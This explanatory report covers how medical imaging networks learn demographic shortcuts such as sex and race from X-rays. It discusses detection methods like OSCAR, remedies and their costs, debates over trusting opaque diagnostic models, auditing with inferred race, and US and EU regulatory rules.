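Researchers can also deliberately create a shortcut and test whether a network uses it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, using brain MRI scans and Alzheimer's disease. They trained networks on data in which most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, then tested them on data with the opposite skew. Accuracy fell most for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training. A similar experiment with race gave weaker evidence, partly because the main dataset included only 85 Black people and the team could not skew it as far.

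The same group developed the idea into a method called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). Their chest X-ray test used 10,000 CheXpert training images, of which 4,975 showed women with an effusion and 4,975 showed men without one. The other 50 were split evenly between men with an effusion and women without one. A network can classify 99.5% of these training images correctly by recognising sex.

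The networks used patients' sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. On a balanced test set, a standard network correctly diagnosed only about 26% of patients in its worst-performing group, which is worse than guessing, because it mostly gave patients the diagnosis associated with their sex.

A probe for sex reached an AUC of 0.92 on the skewed network and 0.91 on a network trained on equal numbers of all four combinations. The two networks encoded sex almost equally, but only the skewed one depended on it heavily for diagnosis. With a second type of network, the probe's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.76. Because the researchers knew which network had the shortcut, the experiment is strong evidence that a probe cannot measure whether a network uses sex for diagnosis.

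OSCAR tries to detect the shortcut from saliency maps, without anyone having to recognise it by eye:

1. Researchers train three networks. One is the disease network under test, one is a disease network trained on balanced data, and one predicts sex.
2. They make a saliency map for every test image and every network, and divide the maps into small blocks.
3. For each network they rank the blocks by importance in each image, then take each block's median rank over all images.
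4. They compare the rankings of the disease network and the sex network, after subtracting whatever the balanced network's ranking already explains. The correlation that remains is a measure of the shortcut.
5. They calculate how much each block contributes to that correlation, which gives a map of the shortcut.

For chest X-rays, the remaining correlation was about 0.9 with the heavily skewed training set. It fell towards zero as the team added more of the rare combinations, which is what a measure of shortcut use should do. The map of the shortcut was spread across the chest. In a parallel test on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the target and gender as the shortcut, the map concentrated on the lower face.

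The method requires a balanced network for comparison, and therefore enough patients in every combination, which a hospital with skewed data lacks. It is also as coarse as the saliency maps it uses, because stretching a 7-by-7 grid over hundreds of smaller blocks adds no information. Neighbouring blocks then have nearly the same ranks, so significance tests that treat them as separate observations probably overstate the certainty.

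The extreme skew also limits how well the result applies to real hospitals. In the experiment, sex predicted effusion almost perfectly, whereas in ordinary data race predicts it with an AUC of 0.54 at most. The experiment shows that networks will use an invisible attribute when it strongly predicts the diagnosis, but not how much they use one that predicts it only weakly.

### Remedies and what they cost

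The simplest remedy is augmentation, in which the training program randomly alters each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast. If one group's X-rays tend to have higher contrast, random changes in contrast make that clue unreliable, so the network is less likely to learn it. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation improves fairness and makes race and other demographics harder for AI to detect. Augmentation takes little extra computation and doesn't require records of patients' race. However, it can weaken only the clues that the alterations disturb, and rotating a chest X-ray doesn't change the shape of the bones.

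Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping X-rays to the lungs as an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, since it cost almost no accuracy on disease, unlike masking. Their own figures for the differences in diagnostic AUC between racial groups give the recommendation only modest support:

| Preparation of the images | Average gap, MIMIC-CXR | Average gap, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.078 |
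| Masking | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment (CLAHE) | 0.028 | 0.071 |

Masking removed the most racial information but left the diagnostic gap at the outside hospital unchanged. Contrast adjustment removed none, yet narrowed the gap nearly as much as cropping did. In this experiment, removing more racial information did not necessarily make diagnosis more equal. The differences are small and the team gives no margin of error, so the ranking of the methods could change in another run.

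Hospitals could instead choose a separate threshold for each group, which would close the gaps where a network ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores. Unlike thresholds by X-ray view, this requires knowing each patient's race. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance make 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Equalising both kinds of error can also require deliberately worsening the results for some groups, which is hard to defend in medicine.

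Two other remedies change how the network is trained. Subgroup robustness rewards a network for improving its results on the group for which it performs worst. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict race or sex from the first network's features, and rewards the first when those predictions fail. According to Trafton, Yang's team found that both methods narrowed the gaps without much loss of accuracy on patients from the training hospital. On five other collections, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the networks again had large gaps. Adversarial training did slightly better on these collections.

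Perhaps the remedies failed to transfer because they corrected for one hospital's mix of patients, equipment and labels. A hospital that buys a network can't assume that the developer's fairness results will hold for its own patients.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that removing race from the features altogether is unlikely to work, because they could hide race from a network only by damaging the X-ray until it was useless for diagnosis. They prefer to train models directly for equal results and have people check for bias.

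It is also hard to confirm that information about a patient's group has been removed from a model. One method finds the direction in the features that best separates two groups and sets each patient's value along it to zero. If the first number reveals race, a patient with the features (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but some information remains if the second number is also slightly higher in one group. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites evidence that such directions can persist after this kind of correction. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction for sex from their skewed networks, classification performance did not change.

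Removing information about an attribute can also do harm when the attribute is medically relevant. Glocker and colleagues cite research showing that a fair model sometimes has to use group membership. If a healthy heart takes up slightly more of the chest's width in women than in men, a network that can recognise sex can apply a different standard to each. Without that information, it must use a single compromise standard, and will then flag too many healthy women and miss too many men with enlarged hearts.

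## Arguments and rules on trusting predictions no one can explain

A hospital can measure how often a diagnostic network is right without knowing which features of an image it uses. Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough to trust the network. Some want hospitals to wait to use these networks until researchers understand the signal, while others think thorough testing matters more than an explanation.

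### The case for caution

Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue. Their concern is oversight. When software misreads an X-ray, the usual safeguard is a radiologist who looks at the same image, but radiologists can't see race there. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model that secretly uses race to misclassify every Black patient, and argue that radiologists would be unable to tell. The argument depends on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

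| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Networks can predict race from chest X-rays | Strong, at least in American hospitals |
| Radiologists cannot | Fairly strong, though the radiologists Yang's team tested had no practice |
| Networks trained to find disease use race in their diagnoses | Unsettled |
| Radiologists would not notice the resulting errors | Partly right |

The argument depends most on the claim that diagnostic networks use race, which is unsettled. Gichoya's team acknowledges that its study did not establish any new disparity in how models perform, and relies on earlier reports that networks miss more disease in some groups. It then writes that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. The earlier reports don't show different health outcomes, because they compared networks' outputs with disease labels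 and did not follow patients' health. They also don't show that networks use race, because a network can perform unequally across groups without using it.

A radiologist who examines the X-ray can spot a missed effusion whoever the patient is, but can't easily spot a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose a network misses 25% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients. A radiologist who reviews 40 ill patients from each group in a month should expect ten misses in one group and eight in the other, a difference nobody would notice even knowing every patient's race. A hospital could find it by counting errors over several years and taking race from its records. Radiologists' inability to see race in the image is therefore less of an obstacle to oversight than the preprint implies. The exception is triage, where a false all-clear may mean that no radiologist looks at the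 image for hours.

Gichoya's team asks for explicit audits by race, sex and age. These would be sensible even if no network had ever predicted race, because a network that misses more disease in one group harms those patients whether the cause is a racial shortcut, poor labels or a badly placed threshold. The team's discovery adds a narrower warning that an image model can still detect race when race is left out of its inputs.

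Gichoya told Emory University (2022) that there is no easy fix, because researchers do not know how the networks recognise race. This is true of fixes that remove the cause, but a hospital can still change a threshold, or stop using a network for some patients, without knowing the mechanism.

### The case for relying on tested accuracy

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues from this kind of practice that opaque decisions are more common in medicine than critics of AI realise, and that evidence that something works can matter more than an explanation of how.

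London contrasts this with an ideal from expert systems, the rule-based programs that preceded deep learning. The system, or the doctor relying on it, should justify a recommendation by showing how it follows from known causes and principles. In much of medicine, knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a justification can sound convincing and still be wrong. Insisting on one might lead a hospital to choose a plausible tool over a more accurate one.

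The comparison with drugs is a good argument against always requiring explanations, but it is weaker for image networks. Researchers usually show that a drug works through randomized trials that track patients' outcomes, but they usually measure a network's accuracy on stored images, where relying on a shortcut can produce the same score as recognizing disease. A new X-ray machine can also change the images a network receives, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same when a hospital changes supplier.

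The sepsis software sold by Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, shows the danger of trusting a model's accuracy without checking it locally. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, 180 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the software. When Michigan Medicine tested it, it failed to flag 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. It identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection. London calls for the kind of test Michigan ran, so the failure does not count against that position, but it shows that a product can reach many hospitals before anyone runs such a test.

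Some philosophers object that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time unaided. An opaque model is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 50% of cases. An interpretable model is right 85% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. If doctors are equally likely to follow a model whether it is right or wrong, the opaque model leads to correct decisions in 82.5% of cases and the interpretable one in 84%. With some other numbers, the opaque model would do better. The objection therefore supports testing doctors and software together, but not preferring interpretable models in every case.

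### Why a heat map cannot vouch for one diagnosis

Many academics and lawmakers want software to give an explanation with each prediction, which would seem to offer both accuracy and understanding. Critics reply that current explanation methods can't provide this for an individual patient.

If a network flags pneumonia and its saliency map marks the lower right lung, where the X-ray has a hazy patch, a doctor will naturally assume that the network responded to the haze, although the map shows only a location. A map that marks a plausible place can therefore make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

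Most explanation methods also simplify the network they describe. A simplification can be accurate on average but badly wrong for one patient, and the explanation map would not show which patient. A demographic shortcut would be particularly hard to catch this way. When Achara's team built networks that used a patient's sex to diagnose fluid around the lung, the map of the shortcut spread across the chest, an area doctors expect a network to use when diagnosing disease.

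This criticism applies to explanations used to reassure people about single cases. Researchers can still use explanation methods to examine thousands of images, form a hypothesis and test it on new patients, as the Google team began to do with generated images. The criticism also doesn't apply to simple models. A doctor can check a biological age calculated from five named measurements, such as the diameter of the aorta, by repeating the measurements.

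### Knee pain that the standard grade did not explain

In research on knee X-rays, an unexplained signal helped to explain a racial gap in pain. Black Americans with osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint, report more knee pain than White Americans whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or radiologists' standard score, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, may miss something in the knee. Researchers developed that grade decades ago in White British populations.

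A team of economists and computer scientists from Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and Microsoft tested these explanations with a network. They used X-rays of 4,172 people from five American sites who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained the network to predict the pain each patient reported, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100, rather than the grade a radiologist had given. If the standard grade left out a source of pain, a network trained to copy the grade would have learned to leave it out too.

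In the 1,295 people kept out of training, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. The team then compared patients with equal severity, first by the standard grade and then by the network's prediction:

| Compared among patients with the same | Remaining racial gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all patients) | 10.6 | – |
| Standard grade | 9.7 | 9% |
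| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The network also accounted for more of the gap in pain by income (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and by education (30%, compared with 8%). It predicted individual pain only modestly, with an R² of 0.16 compared with 0.10 for the grade, so most of the variation between people remained unexplained. It could still account for part of the gaps between groups because individual variation largely averages out across a group.

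The racial gap could have shrunk even if the network had learned nothing about knees. If it recognised Black patients from the X-ray and predicted more pain for them, comparing patients with equal predictions would narrow the gap anyway. The team checked that the network's predictions still tracked pain after adjustment for race, income and education, and that they tracked it better than the standard grade did within each group. These checks show that the network learned something about knees, but they don't rule out that it also used race.

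In a better check, the team removed every Black patient from the training set. A network trained on the rest could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, but it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The team thinks these networks did better because they learned kinds of damage that are more common in underserved patients. Some of the difference could instead come from recognising race, though Banerjee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model for grading osteoarthritis could not identify race from knee X-rays.

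Several other features of the study make its main finding credible:

- The team did not analyse the held-out patients until it had fixed the whole training procedure.
- Networks trained at four sites and tested at the fifth accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade.
- The predictions still tracked pain after adjustment for site, age, body mass index, earlier injuries and smoking.
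- Among patients with equal pain at the start, a prediction one standard deviation worse meant 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later.
- Where MRI scans were available, radiologists' MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap and the network for 52%.

None of these checks identified the feature. Nineteen measures that radiologists already use, including the standard grade, accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the remaining 27% is unexplained. The evidence also comes from a single research programme and provides little information about treatment. The team calculated that replacing the standard grade with its own would double the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for joint replacement, from 11% to 22%. It calls this analysis speculative because it could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the extra operations would relieve pain.

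The study is a good example of the evidence London's position requires. The reasons to trust the network are that it was tested against an outcome patients reported themselves and that the most likely shortcuts were checked. But a surgeon considering an irreversible operation would have good reason to want to know what feature the network detects, since repairable and irreparable sources of pain could produce the same score.

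### Inferring race to check for unequal care

Zou, Gichoya and colleagues argue in *Implications of predicting race variables from medical images* (2023) that predicting race from images raises concerns about discrimination but could also help to monitor disparities in health care and suggest new risk factors.

Zou gives an example of harm in the Stanford HAI interview *Hidden Racial Variables* (2023). Suppose patients of one race live mostly near clinics with type A X-ray machines, while most of the lung disease in a network's training data came from type B machines. The network may learn to treat the look of a type B image as a sign of disease, and then underdiagnose people scanned on type A. The error comes from the machine type rather than race, so an auditor could find it by comparing results between machines, without any information about race. Hiding race from the network would not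 help unless it also hid the machine type.

Inferring race is useful for audits when patient records don't include it. A hospital without this data can't tell whether one racial group receives worse care, and Zou suggests using the inferred race instead. This works for averages over many patients even when some inferences are wrong, but the errors make the gap in care look smaller than it is.

Suppose 1,000 ill patients include 50 who are Black, and a disease network misses 30% of the Black patients and 20% of the others. A race classifier labels 46 of the 50 as Black, along with 66 of the other 950. Only 41% of the people it labels Black are Black, so the miss rate in that group is 24%, compared with 20% in the rest. An audit based on these labels would report a gap of four points instead of the real ten. An auditor who has true race labels for a sample of patients can correct this by dividing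 the apparent gap by the difference between the two groups' actual shares of Black patients (4.1/0.41 = 10).

The correction assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the disease network's mistakes. This may well be false for image networks. If portable X-rays make both networks less reliable, both will make more mistakes on the same patients, and the audit could exaggerate a gap or conceal it.

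Inferred race also needs checking in each place and for each type of image. For example, the weak predictions that Duffy and colleagues got from heart ultrasound may have come largely from signs of illness. An audit based on such a classifier would partly compare sicker patients with healthier ones, and the result would be mistaken for a racial difference. American networks' predictions matched census categories in Asia poorly, which is a reason not to use these networks abroad at all.

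Zou also hopes that AI could describe patients more finely than usual categories such as "Asian", which covers people of both South Asian and East Asian descent. That is possible in principle, but the chest X-ray networks described so far learned from those same crude categories. Researchers would need records of ancestry or family origin to tell whether any finer groups AI found were meaningful.

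### Removing race from medical data or recording it

Some people understandably prefer to keep race out of medical software. Racial categories are crude, past medical formulas have used them badly, and a model that isn't given a patient's race can't apply an explicit rule based on it. Some countries prohibit collecting data on race and ethnicity altogether.

Leaving race out of a program's inputs may not prevent bias. One commercial program selected patients for extra care without using race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict health care costs as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients seek or receive less care than equally ill White patients, their costs were lower, and the program referred fewer of them. Researchers could find this only because they had records of the patients' race.

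Removing racial information from images is harder still, because no one has isolated it in an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues want datasets to include self-reported race where possible. They consider it a better label than genetic ancestry for this purpose, because discrimination depends on how people see one another and doctors rarely know a patient's ancestry.

Few datasets allow such tests. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of 23 chest X-ray collections. Most reported age and sex, but only two reported race or ethnicity and only one reported insurance.

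Separating the two uses of race resolves much of the disagreement. A developer can keep race out of a model's inputs and still use recorded race to check its results, just as an examiner can mark papers without names and later compare the marks by school. Some objections to recording race remain, because the records can leak or be used for other purposes, staff may enter race wrongly, and patients may decline to give it. Inferring race from images does not avoid the privacy objection and arguably makes it worse, because patients who chose not to disclose their race would have no say in it.

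### What an auditor can do without knowing the feature

An auditor can compare a network's error rates between groups, test it at a new hospital and monitor it after installation without knowing which features it uses. These methods need accurate disease labels and enough patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 25% in Black patients and 20% in White patients, an auditor would need about 720 ill Black patients if there were nearly four times as many ill White patients, as in MIMIC-CXR. If one X-ray in ten shows the disease and 17% of patients are Black, that means collecting about 42,000 X-rays. Auditing combined groups, such as older Black women, would take far more X-rays. A small hospital that finds no significant gap has learned little about whether one exists, and pooling results from several hospitals would help.

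Monitoring has to continue because images change when a department replaces a machine or updates its software. Confirmed diagnoses take time, but a hospital can see within weeks whether the share of patients a network flags has jumped in one group or on one machine. If it has, the hospital still has to review the images to look for the cause.

Other tasks do require knowing which feature the network uses. An auditor who knew that a network relied on contrast settings could predict that it would fail after a software update and test for that in advance, whereas one who knew only its past accuracy would have to wait for errors. An auditor also needs to know the feature to judge whether a difference between groups is legitimate. If a network gives Black patients lower scores for fluid around the lung, this could reflect smaller effusions or a shortcut through race, and the auditor can't tell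 which from the scores alone. Researchers also need to know the feature before they can claim to have discovered a biological sign or tell a patient why the software flagged them.

This kind of inspection is easier for software that uses a table of named variables. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a program for predicting how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could concentrate on those likely to leave soon. The program learned that people from poorer postcodes stay longer, which would have directed help away from them, and the hospital abandoned it before use. A postcode is easy to see in a list of inputs, but an image network's inputs are pixels, so a similar proxy would probably show up only in results broken down by group.

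### What the rules require

Regulators have had little of this evidence in the past. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of 151 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by November 2021. Only 64% used clinical data for validation, and 34% had data from more than one institution. Patients' demographics were reported for 4%, and the machines used for 5%. Few buyers could have told from this whether a product worked equally well for their own patients.

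In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant patient groups as well as overall, and plan how to monitor devices after sale. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers. Results by group would reveal unequal performance whether or not inferred race caused it, but the recommendation does not require manufacturers to find out which attributes their networks encode.

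In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued an anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It covers hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money. As issued, the rule forbids them to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patients. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

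The wording fits a risk calculator with a box for race much better than an image network. An X-ray is not an obvious measure of race, so a hospital could search its software carefully and still miss a network that infers race internally. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that network, but the hospital would probably learn of a problem only by comparing results between groups.

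The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. Developers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act as adopted lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict safeguards, where other data would not be enough. This partly settles the dispute over recording race, in favour of using it for checks. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

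The AI Act also comes closest to addressing inferred attributes directly. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data, meaning data derived from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, to sort individuals by inferred race. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which might cover the kind of audit Zou proposes. The Act gives faces and fingerprints as examples of biometric data, and it is unclear whether a chest X-ray also counts. Even if it does, a diagnostic network that merely encodes race would probably fall outside the ban, because it sorts patients by disease.
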